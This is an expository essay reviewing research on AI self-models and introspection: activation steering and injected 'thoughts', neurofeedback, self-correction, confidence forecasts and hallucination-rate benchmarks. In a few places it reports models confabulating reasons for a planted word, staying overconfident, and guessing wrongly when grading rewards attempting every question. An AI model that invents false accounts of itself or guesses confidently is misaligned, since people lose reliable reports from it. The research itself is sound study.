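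Separable effects don't prove that a monkey has a self-model. A monkey might have learned to bet low when it answered slowly, and an injection that disrupted this habit would impair its betting but not its memory. Miyamoto and colleagues found no difference in response time between high and low bets, which makes this habit unlikely. But a silenced area might have relayed the strength of a memory to the circuits that choose a bet, without representing anything about the monkey's chance of being right. The experiments are strong evidence that the monkeys' confidence depends on something besides the processes that produce their answers, but much weaker evidence about what that something represents.

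### A network that tracks its own attention

Researchers can add a self-model to an artificial network or remove it. Wilterson and Graziano (2021) did this in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* to test attention schema theory. According to this theory, the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it, called the attention schema, much as it controls the arm using a model of the arm.

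Their agent played a game in which it caught a falling ball with a paddle. It saw a grid of 10 by 10 pixels, where random noise nearly hid the ball whenever it was outside a "spotlight" of 3 by 3 pixels. The agent could move both the paddle and the spotlight. On each step, it gained half a point if the ball was inside the spotlight and lost half a point if it wasn't. It also gained 2 points for catching the ball or lost 2 points for missing it. A second grid, the attention schema, showed where the spotlight was but contained no information about the ball.

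After training, the agent scored about 3.5 out of 5 points for tracking the ball. When the researchers blanked out the second grid, its performance fell sharply, although the spotlight worked as before. An agent trained without the schema from the start reached only about 0.4 points. That agent could in principle have located the spotlight by looking for the patch without noise, and Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that a larger network or longer training might have succeeded.

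The attention schema in this agent is clearly a separate part, but its effects can't be separated from the skill of tracking the ball. It could still be a self-model, because tracking the ball required the agent to control its own attention, and losing information about its attention should impair that skill. A finer test would divide the skill into components. With the schema switched off, the agent could still move the spotlight and see clearly inside it, but it no longer had a reliable signal of where the spotlight was.

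Blanking out the grid may also have harmed the agent because it had never seen an empty grid during training. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) used a better control in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*. They also replaced the built-in schema with a black square that the agent could move freely on a second grid. The square started where the spotlight did but didn't have to follow it.

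The agent learned to use the square to keep track of its attention. A separate network could identify the spotlight's exact position 60% of the time from the agent's noisy view of the ball alone, and 81% of the time when the square was added. The square gave only hints about the spotlight's position and didn't copy its movements, but the agent did as well as one with a built-in copy. When the researchers made the square move at random, the agent's tracking score fell from 3.74 to 0.93 out of a possible 4 points. The grid still contained a square, so unfamiliarity with an empty grid can't explain the drop.

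The square was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the agent could see where the spotlight was, so moving the square at random did little harm, although the square's learned position still carried information about the spotlight. The same kind of self-model can therefore be essential to a skill in one environment and nearly irrelevant in another, and an experimenter who tested only one environment could reach the wrong conclusion about separability.

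An attention schema can affect more than control. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), one network had to judge the attention of another. It was right 81% of the time when both had a schema, 71% when only the network being judged had one, and 55% when only the judging network had one. The schema seems to have made a network's attention easier for other networks to judge, an effect that a test of the network's own skill would not detect.

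### Using an action without recording it

A system may also use information about itself without storing it in a form that anyone can read. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, calls this the encoding gap. Ye built a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next, and had it predict a four-channel signal. The network's own actions changed one channel.

In one experiment, Ye compared two predictors that read the network's state. One also received a copy of the network's current action, and its prediction error was about 81% lower. When Ye replaced the copy with zero, this predictor's error rose about 17-fold, so it was using the action.

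In another experiment, the actions came in bursts. Ye trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state, to detect whether the network had acted within the last 50 steps. The probe detected only 12.3% of these moments, even though Ye had also trained the network to make this information readable. When Ye added a running average of the size of the network's recent actions as an input to the network, the probe detected 56.5%.

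Predictive use of the current action did not depend on the readable record, a running average. Knowing the action reduced the prediction error by 80.7% with the running average and by 81.1% without it.

But the gap is narrower than its name suggests. The predictors used the current action, whereas the probe tested for a past one. In these experiments an action changed the signal immediately, so remembering a burst was of little use once it had ended. The added running average also nearly supplied the probe's answer. Most of the figures come from a single training run.

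Ye's network could encode its current action. In a version where actions took effect two steps later, Ye trained the network to represent whether it was acting, and a classifier read this correctly 95.3% of the time. Accuracy was still 94.9% after the extra training signal stopped. In a comparison network, where random noise replaced the network's own actions, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 53.9%. Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of itself only if the representation helps it predict. The results as a whole support the more modest claim that predicting well doesn't guarantee a readable record of what the system has done.

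### Overwriting an agent's estimate

Agent B is an example of a clear pass. Suppose an experimenter lowers its stored success rate for "database" tasks from 0.7 to 0.5. Agent B now calculates that an attempt is worth 20 × 0.5 − 10 = 0 points, so it asks for help. If the experimenter makes it attempt the tasks anyway, it still succeeds 70% of the time.

The experimenter can also make the reverse change by restoring the 0.7 and secretly damaging one of the agent's tools. The agent's true success rate may then fall to 0.4 while its stored rate stays at 0.7. Agent B will keep attempting the tasks until feedback corrects the stored rate.

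Agent A also passes this version of the test, because a stored value can be just as easy to overwrite as a self-model. If the experimenter changes the agent's stored value from 4 to 0, it starts asking for help, and its skill stays the same.

To tell the agents apart, the experimenter has to check whether the altered number has the effects that a false belief about success would have. Suppose that after overwriting both numbers, the experimenter announces that a failure will now cost only 4 points. For an agent that succeeds half the time, an attempt is worth

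10 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3

points, which is more than the 2 points for asking. Agent B starts attempting the tasks again, as an agent with a 50% success rate should. Agent A still has a value of 0 and keeps asking for help. A success rate of 0.5 explains Agent B's choices under both sets of payoffs. Under the old payoffs, Agent A's value of 0 matched the same rate, but an agent that put its success rate at 0.5 would have started attempting the tasks again under the new ones.

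The experimenter can make a more precise change in Agent C. If the experimenter lowers its estimate of the migration tool's reliability from 0.8 to 0.6, its predicted success on database tasks falls to 0.875 × 0.6 = 0.525, and the agent asks for help. It still attempts spreadsheet tasks, which need a different tool. The false estimate affects only the jobs that depend on the migration tool, so it works as an estimate of that tool's reliability and not as a general signal to be cautious.

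### A self-model spread across the system

Agents B and C are easy to test because each estimate has its own place in memory. Real networks may not keep them separate. When Ye looked for separate groups of dimensions representing the network and the world, the groups overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, count a self-model as one of four components of a "functional self", but say that these need not be separate modules. In an agent built on a language model, the self-model might be spread across the model's parameters, the text it is currently processing and an external memory. They propose using selective interventions to identify each component by what it does.

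A distributed self-model could fail a crude test of separability and still be a self-model. Suppose an agent has a success estimate of 0.7 and a setting of 0.3 that controls how carefully it checks its work. It stores only their sum, 1.0, in one memory location and their difference, 0.4, in another. Whenever the agent needs the estimate, it adds the two stored numbers and halves the result.

An experimenter can change the estimate without changing the setting for checking, even though each stored number affects both. Lowering both numbers by 0.2 reduces the estimate to 0.5 and leaves the setting at 0.3. Lowering only the first number by 0.2 reduces the estimate to 0.6 and the setting to 0.2, so the agent becomes less confident and more careless. An experimenter who tries only this second change may wrongly conclude that confidence and skill are inseparable.

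No such coordinated change exists if a system predicts its output only by producing it, like the calculator that "predicts" whether 9 × 4 is even by working out 36. Any change to how it multiplies also changes the prediction. The step that checks the last digit could be altered separately, but it contains no information about how well the calculator multiplies. Such a system fails the test because it has no model of its own skill to change.

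In practice, it may be hard to tell a distributed self-model from no self-model. If a system has only two memory locations, an experimenter can quickly find the change that alters only the estimate. In a network with billions of parameters, failure to find such a change may just mean that nobody has tried the right combination.

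## Do language models monitor their own internal states?

Researchers can read and overwrite every number a language model computes, so they can put the model into a known internal state, ask it about that state and check the answer. In a monkey, an experimenter can silence part of the brain but can't insert a particular thought.

### Activations and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The model's parameters are fixed after training, but its activations depend on the text.

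Researchers can often associate a concept with a direction in these lists. They record the activations while the model reads a request to talk about bread, then subtract the average activations for many other words. The difference, *v*, is the direction for bread. To steer the model, they add a multiple of *v* to its activations *h* while it processes some other text:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

For example, imagine a model with only two activations per token. If they are (5, 2) for bread and (4, 0) on average for other words, then *v* is (1, 2). With a strength *α* of 2, steering changes activations of (3, 1) to (5, 5). A model steered this way tends to bring up bread even when the text has nothing to do with it.

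### Injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models notice such steering, using nine Claude models from the Claude 3 series to Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey told each model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey steered the model towards one of 50 concepts, starting just before the question and continuing through the answer.

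An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because steering changes what the model writes. A model that has just written about bread for no reason could infer from its own text, as any reader could, that something is wrong.

Opus 4 and 4.1 did best but succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and strength. Lindsey recorded no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Models often missed weak injections, while strong ones took over the answer or made it incoherent. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied any injected thought and then said that the ocean remained calm.

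Steering did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, which suggests that its reports of injected concepts did not come from a general bias toward yes. When Lindsey used random directions, the model reported an injection on only 9 of 100 trials, even at four times the usual strength. Some information about the injected concepts must therefore have reached the answers, but these results do not show what the model was detecting.

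### Labels and scores computed from activations

Neurofeedback is a technique in which people see a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted it to language models. They recorded a model's activations as it read sentences about everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her. They labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to where its activations fell along a chosen direction. In one version, the direction separated moral from immoral actions. In another, it was a principal component, one of the directions that capture most of the variation in the activations.

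Ji-An and colleagues gave a language model a series of sentences with labels that came from the model's own activations. The model then predicted the label of a new sentence better than chance. When the prompt told it to imitate one of the labels, its activations shifted towards that label. They concluded that the model could monitor and control these activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel dispute this conclusion in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They set two conditions for introspection, the first being privileged access. To check whether the input alone was enough to predict the labels, they trained a classifier on the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them. It predicted the principal-component labels at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, and they found similar results for the 70B version. The model could therefore have learned the labels from the sentences,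 as an outside reader could.

Singh and colleagues also shuffled the moral labels at random before using them to find a direction. The new direction was still a property of the activations, but it no longer matched anything a reader could find in the sentences. The models' accuracy fell to roughly that of always guessing the more common label. This is weaker evidence that the models lack access to their activations, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from examples even for a system that can inspect it. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the original results don't require privileged access, and they don't rule out that a similar experiment could require it.

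In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested models on conflicting beliefs. For example, a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt contains evidence for Rome. They measured how strongly the model's layers favoured each answer, sorted the results into three levels and had the model learn from examples to predict the level. Singh and colleagues matched the models' performance with a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome". For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier predicted the level correctly 57% of the time for the true belief and 50% for the false one, compared with 48% and 42% for the model. The classifier had no information that there was a conflict. It may have relied on how common the names are, because models recall facts about common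 names more reliably.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a representation of the false answer without changing the text, and the model's reports shifted, so the representation affects the report. But if a model bases its report on the names, changing its representation of a name would change the report even if the model had no access to its beliefs as such.

The control experiments have a similar problem. If label 1 goes with kind actions, a model that tries to imitate that label will plan to write about kindness, which will shift its activations. Aoki and colleagues point out that this could happen even when researchers overwrite what the model writes. They therefore had four open models repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and told them only to maximise a score, without revealing what it measured. A probe calculated the score from the model's activations, for instance from how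 positive they made the sentence appear. In a second condition, the score rewarded the opposite, and in a third it was random.

The rewarded condition produced a significantly higher probe output, or more positive judgments by the model itself, than the opposite condition in 45 of 120 comparisons. The effects were all small, and more than half came from one dataset. Qwen3-8B showed an effect in 19 of 30 comparisons, but the larger Qwen3-32B did in only 6. Some of the difference may come from the scores shown to the model rather than from control. If the probe's output is 0.7, the model sees a score of 70 in one condition and 30 in the other, and a conversation full of high scores may read as more positive.

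A later study, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of control. A model might use its activations to choose which sentences to write, or it might change how it processes a sentence regardless of who wrote it. If another model writes the sentences, only the second kind is possible.

### When the prompt is strange instead

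Concept injection avoids these problems because the text is the same with or without an injection. Singh and colleagues accept that it meets their condition of privileged access. Their other condition, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a state that represents something about another of the system's states. Access to activations isn't enough, because everything a network does depends on its activations. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative gets the answer from its activations, but nobody takes this to be introspection.

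They imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very reliable, but it would only be a relay switch in Ramsey's sense. They also note that in Lindsey's experiment, something unusual happened in the network on every injection trial and no others. A model could therefore succeed by responding to anything out of the ordinary.

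To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This made the input strange, but the researchers did not manipulate the activations.

The researchers tested open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. When the only answers allowed were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false reports. But both also reported injections on gaslight trials, which may have been because neither answer let them report a manipulated prompt. When the researchers added that option, Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that someone had altered its activations, while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma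 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and failed with three. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, even with two options.

This is strong evidence that these models don't detect injections specifically, but weaker evidence that they don't monitor themselves. A gaslight prompt also changes a model's activations, because the model reads it. A model that correctly detected an unusual state but not its source would make the same mistakes, just as a person may notice a song stuck in their head without knowing where they heard it. Singh and colleagues grant that a model could monitor its states without knowing where they come from. They add that a model could pass their test without meeting the second condition, by learning to recognise the trace each manipulation leaves.

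They conclude that the current evidence is insufficient, not that language models can't introspect. They could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used, and they think training could probably teach models to tell the two manipulations apart.

### Noticing something without knowing what

We would expect a model with access to an injected thought to know roughly what the thought was about. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this by repeating Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection up to 53.9% of the time and Llama up to 31.7%, depending on the layer. Neither model falsely reported an injection on control trials. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%.

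When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words unrelated to the injected concept. A model that could partly identify an injection of "bread" should sometimes guess a related word, such as "cake".

Correct names also came later in Qwen's answers than wrong guesses did, after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, compared with about 12. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the question, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in later layers. Steering during the answer therefore seems to produce many of the correct names, because it pushes the model towards talking about the concept whether or not the model has detected anything. Naming the concept, which Lindsey required for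 a success, therefore adds little evidence of introspection.

Some of the detections were also false because, at many layers, steering made Qwen as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald then looked at layers where this didn't happen. At one of these, Qwen still claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it gave any of these answers, so a bias toward saying yes explains only part of the effect.

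Lederman and Mahowald classify what remains as introspection. They compare it with an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which holds that people can detect that something has happened in their thinking but make up what it was. On this account, generic sensitivity to anomalies may be how introspection works rather than an alternative explanation.

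### Inside the network

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each respond to particular content. Some features in the later layers, called gates, promote the answer "No" and are active by default. Earlier features, called evidence carriers, each respond most to injections in a particular direction. Together they suppress the gates, and the model can then answer "Yes". When the researchers set the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

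The researchers also found evidence against a simple bias towards "Yes". If detection depended only on how far an injection pushed the activations along a single "yes" direction, the model could not detect both *v* and −*v*, because if one pushed it towards "Yes", the other would push it towards "No". But in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected the difference between the two concepts whichever one the researchers subtracted from the other.

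The ability to detect injections seems to come from a particular stage of training. Before Gemma learned to act as an assistant, it reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. Another model, OLMo, detected injections better than chance only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Lindsey points out that models never encounter injections during training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose.

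Training may also hide some of this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its rate of false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. The measured detection rate therefore depends partly on how readily a model reports an injection, so the modest rates of Claude Opus 4.1 and these open models are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

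Detection is separate from naming the concept in that the two depend on largely different parts of Gemma. But a general anomaly detector could have the same structure, with many features that each respond to one kind of deviation and a default answer that they can override. To find out whether the circuit responds specifically to injections, researchers could give Gemma the gaslight prompts and check whether the same carriers suppress the same gates.

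A bias towards answering yes can't explain how a model correctly locates an injection. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave three smaller open models a prompt with ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which it was. Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, the models picked the right position on 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions, though the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well. Injecting random directions of the same size produced results below chance, so the models weren't just finding the token with the largest change. The models also did poorly when the researchers wrote the concept's word at that position instead of injecting it, though one more word in a list may not look unusual.

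Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. One group mainly affects whether the model reports a change, and the other which position it names. They copied the first group's activity from an injection at one position and the second group's from an injection at another. The models named the second position on 38% to 40% of trials and the first on 3% to 5%.

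Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report is accurate, depends on the change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. Much of their disagreement with Singh and colleagues is therefore about what introspection requires. The circuits show that models have usable information about where their activations have changed, but not that models represent the change as a change in their own processing.

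### Reports that share a cause with choices

An injection puts a model into a state it might never reach by itself. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, instead studied a model's learned preferences. They extended the experiment in which models reported the random weights behind their choices, to test whether the reports and choices had a common cause.

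Early in training, the decision weights behind Qwen3-32B's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The model therefore learned to use roughly the intended weights well before it reported its own weights accurately.

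The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models, each made up of an accurate reporter and an inaccurate reporter that chose equally well. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in accurate reporters, but it depended most on layer 49 in inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report its preferences only if it stores them in early enough layers for its existing machinery for describing things to use them.

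The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the behaviour. This makes it less likely that their reports came from a separately memorised description. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't reliably classify a single model.

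A model's report about its choice can share a cause with the choice without the model monitoring itself. The models were choosing for fictional characters, for example picking a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. A model may have learned that Samsa dislikes noise and used this both to choose a machine and to answer a question about the choice. It would then be using a representation of Samsa, not of its own decision process.

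### An alarm or a monitor

Singh and colleagues describe evidence that would make it more likely that a model has a genuine monitor of its own processing. An internal state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and to the abnormality itself rather than a side effect such as large activations. Other parts of the model should also use this state, for example to express doubt about an answer.

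Mistaking a gaslight prompt for an injection is not entirely a failure by the first of these standards, because the prompt may also have made the model's processing abnormal. Zou and colleagues' results with random directions are evidence against the explanation that models detect only the most obvious side effect of an injection, the size of the change. There is much less evidence that models use such a state for anything except answering researchers' questions about it.

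The best candidate for self-monitoring comes from another experiment, in which Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind as it read a sentence. Lindsey replaced the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations for the original sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting "bread" after the replaced answer had no such effect.

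The model seems to have compared the word with a trace of what it had been about to say. If so, it used information about its earlier state to judge its output, and a false trace gave it a false belief about itself. But it may have made the simpler check of whether the word fitted the earlier part of the conversation. The injection had changed the model's activations for that part, so "bread" would have seemed to fit. A reader makes the same kind of check when a character in a novel says something odd, and it requires no information about the reader's own intentions.

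## What drives adaptation when a language model corrects its mistakes?

A model that disowns an odd word has caught one mistake in one conversation. Operators usually also want an agent that gets one task wrong to do better at the next. An agent can improve in this way without representing anything about itself, as Agent A does whenever a failure lowers its stored value. To find out what drives the improvement, we have to trace what carries information from the error to the later behaviour and check whether that information is about the task or about the agent.

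### Four routes from an error to a change

An agent built on a language model consists of the model and a harness, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness is an ordinary program that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and stores its results. The model retains nothing between calls, so an error can affect later calls only by changing the model's parameters or the text the harness gives it.

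Suppose an agent fails a database task because it queries a column named "customer" when the real name is "client_id". The developer could use this failure in training. In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the average. If six of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.75. The program makes each successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.25, and each failed one less likely, with a weight of 0.75. The average is an estimate of the model's success rate, but the program uses it only to set the size of the update and then discards it. This is blind change in Koch's sense. The model learns to state its chance of success only if the training rewards that, as Hathidara's did.

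The harness could instead put the failed task and the correct query into the prompt as an example, which researchers call in-context learning. The parameters stay the same, and the information lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. A worked example gives the agent information about the database, not about itself. If the prompt also listed the agent's last ten tasks and their results, the agent could calculate a success rate like Agent B's.

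The agent might also just correct the query and try again. If the database returns "unknown column: customer", the agent can look up the right name. This message is more useful than a thermostat's error signal because it identifies the fault, but the fault is in the query. Another model given the same query and message could make the same repair. The retry needs no information about the agent except that this attempt failed.

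Finally, the agent could write a note that the harness stores in a file and loads in later sessions. The note might describe the database ("The column is named client_id") or the agent itself ("I often guess column names without checking them"). The note about guessing could be part of a self-model if it affects what the agent does.

Noah Shinn and colleagues published a method called *Reflexion* in 2023. The philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) explains in *Autoreflection* that an agent using this method writes a critique of its failed attempt and applies it to the next one. The critique may describe the agent's own mistake, but the agent writes it after learning that the attempt failed. It is harder to tell whether a model can find its errors by itself.

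### Correcting an answer without outside help

Jie Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when asked to correct them without outside feedback. Critics have also pointed out that some earlier successes used the correct answers to decide which responses the model should revise. For example, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions right, and the harness asks it to revise only the 40 it got wrong. If each question has four options, the model can pick one of the other three at random and still raise its score to about 73, because the harness has already found all the errors.

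More recent results depend heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five sets of models to revise their answers without tools, correct answers or human feedback. Averaged across models, revision improved the scores on every benchmark, but by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the contrast most clearly. The figures are percentages of all questions:

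| Task | Right at first | Right after revision | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.75 | 13.25 |
| Multiple-choice expert exam | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |

On the logic puzzles, the model corrected about 74% of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones.

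In each logic puzzle, the model had to choose values that made a formula true. These puzzles can be hard to solve, but an answer is easy to check. For example, if the formula is "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*)" and the model answers that *x* is true and *z* is false, it can go through the formula and find that the second bracket is false. The check uses the formula and the proposed answer, so it would work equally well on another model's answer, and it counts as self-correction only because the answer is the model's own.

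A model can improve its answer without detecting an error, by solving the problem again. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured detection and correction separately on harder versions of school maths problems. Claude detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, so it must have corrected many without detecting them. All three models tested became worse at correcting their errors when they were told where the errors were.

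Li also found that GPT-3.5 solved 66% of the problems and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the stronger DeepSeek model solved 94% and corrected 16.7% of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer errors but that these are harder to correct. However, DeepSeek made only about 30 errors in 500 problems, so its correction rate is based on about five corrections.

An instruction to revise can also make a model change its answer whether or not the answer needs changing. In Codenames, a game where a player gives one-word clues to a set of target words, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A model that replaces nearly every answer isn't judging which ones are wrong. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a related account of repeated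 revision, in which the instructions activate concepts that reduce the model's uncertainty and lead it to a stable answer.

A language model may detect an error but be unable to fix it, so a failure to correct the error doesn't show that the model failed to detect it. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) uses this point in testing small language models with outside help, on the reasoning that a model that can't improve with help won't improve without it. A failure to improve with help would set an upper limit on what self-correction can achieve, but it wouldn't show whether the model had any information about its errors.

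### Forecasts before and after failure

A model that knows its limits should be able to name something it can't do. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write questions they could not answer. Nearly all of them wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew, and larger models did no better. They could have asked for the time at which the question was written, or for the two large prime factors of a given number. A model needs only some grasp of what language models can do to think of such questions, not detailed knowledge of its own past performance.

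Models do better when they judge particular tasks. Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident and better at distinguishing the two kinds of task, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

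Two details of the contract experiment, in which models could accept or decline paid coding tasks, limit what it shows about self-knowledge. The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so a model could have made perfect forecasts by judging how hard each task was for language models in general. The researchers also told the models in the prompt that accepting a contract and failing showed overconfidence, and that they should be more careful in future. Some models accepted fewer contracts after failures, but they may have been following this instruction.

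Another part of the analysis helps to show whether the failures acted through the models' estimates. If losses made a model more cautious directly, as they do with Agent A, it should demand a higher chance of success after losing money. Barkan and colleagues used each model's cut-offs in stated confidence to work out how averse it was to risk. If the cut-off is *p* when the model has made *w* dollars, accepting and declining have the same value at that point:

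*p* *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Here *u* measures how much the model values each amount. Suppose the cut-off is 0.8 when the model has made no money. If we set *u*(0) to 0 and *u*(1) to 1, then *u*(−1) must be −4, so the model gives losing a dollar four times as much weight as winning one.

All the models were averse to risk in this sense. For most of them, though, the aversion stayed roughly constant until they had lost more than two dollars and was lower after that, so their cut-offs did not rise as their losses grew. This is some evidence that the models declined contracts because failures had lowered their estimates of success. It isn't conclusive, because a model's balance is a poor record of how often it has failed, and because the models gave the estimate and the decision in the same reply.

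Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to revise their forecasts during longer software tasks, after each of up to 70 tool calls. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would eventually solve, which made their forecasts more informative for a while. Their confidence then slowly rose on the tasks they would fail, too.

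Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend when a second agent, built on the same model, judged the partial record of the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, although it solved 27% of the tasks. The estimates fell both on tasks it would solve and on tasks it would fail. A program that subtracted 20 points at each checkpoint, without reading the work, would produce much the same pattern. A forecast can therefore change a lot, and even move closer to the true average, without being based on any information about how well the current attempt is going.

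Changing the instructions had a similar effect. Kaddour and colleagues asked some agents to look for bugs in the finished work before estimating its chance of being correct. This lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 points on successful ones, so the instruction reduced its confidence but made it no better at finding failures. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 16 points on failed tasks and 8 on successful ones, which suggests that it had found real bugs, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

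### When declining is a habit

Developers can also train a model to admit that it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, reports a "hallucination rate" that measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Rates vary widely among leading models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, on the version of the test then in use. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% on version 1.1.

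The rate alone can't show that Gemini 4 Argon has much more information about which questions it can answer. For example, suppose two models can each answer 50 of 100 questions. The first answers those 50 correctly, declines 45 of the others and guesses wrongly on 5. Its rate is 10%, because it gave wrong answers to 5 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. The second declines 80 questions at random, then answers 10 of the remaining 20 correctly and 10 wrongly, so its rate is 10 out of 90, or 11%. The rates are almost the same, even though the second model declines questions without regard to whether it can answer them.

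Some very small models also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B scored 8%, and Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as the lowest of all, at 1%, on an earlier version of the leaderboard. Their names suggest they have only 1 to 2 billion parameters. A trained habit of declining most questions is a simpler explanation for their low rates than an unusual ability to judge what they know.

A high rate doesn't show that a model lacks self-knowledge, either. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score on the test, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered 12% wrongly, which is 57% of the questions it didn't get right and slightly above GPT-6 Astra's rate. A model with a high rate may be unsure and guess anyway, as the capuchins may have done. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original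 test, it pointed out that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives models and the companies that train them a reason to attempt every question.

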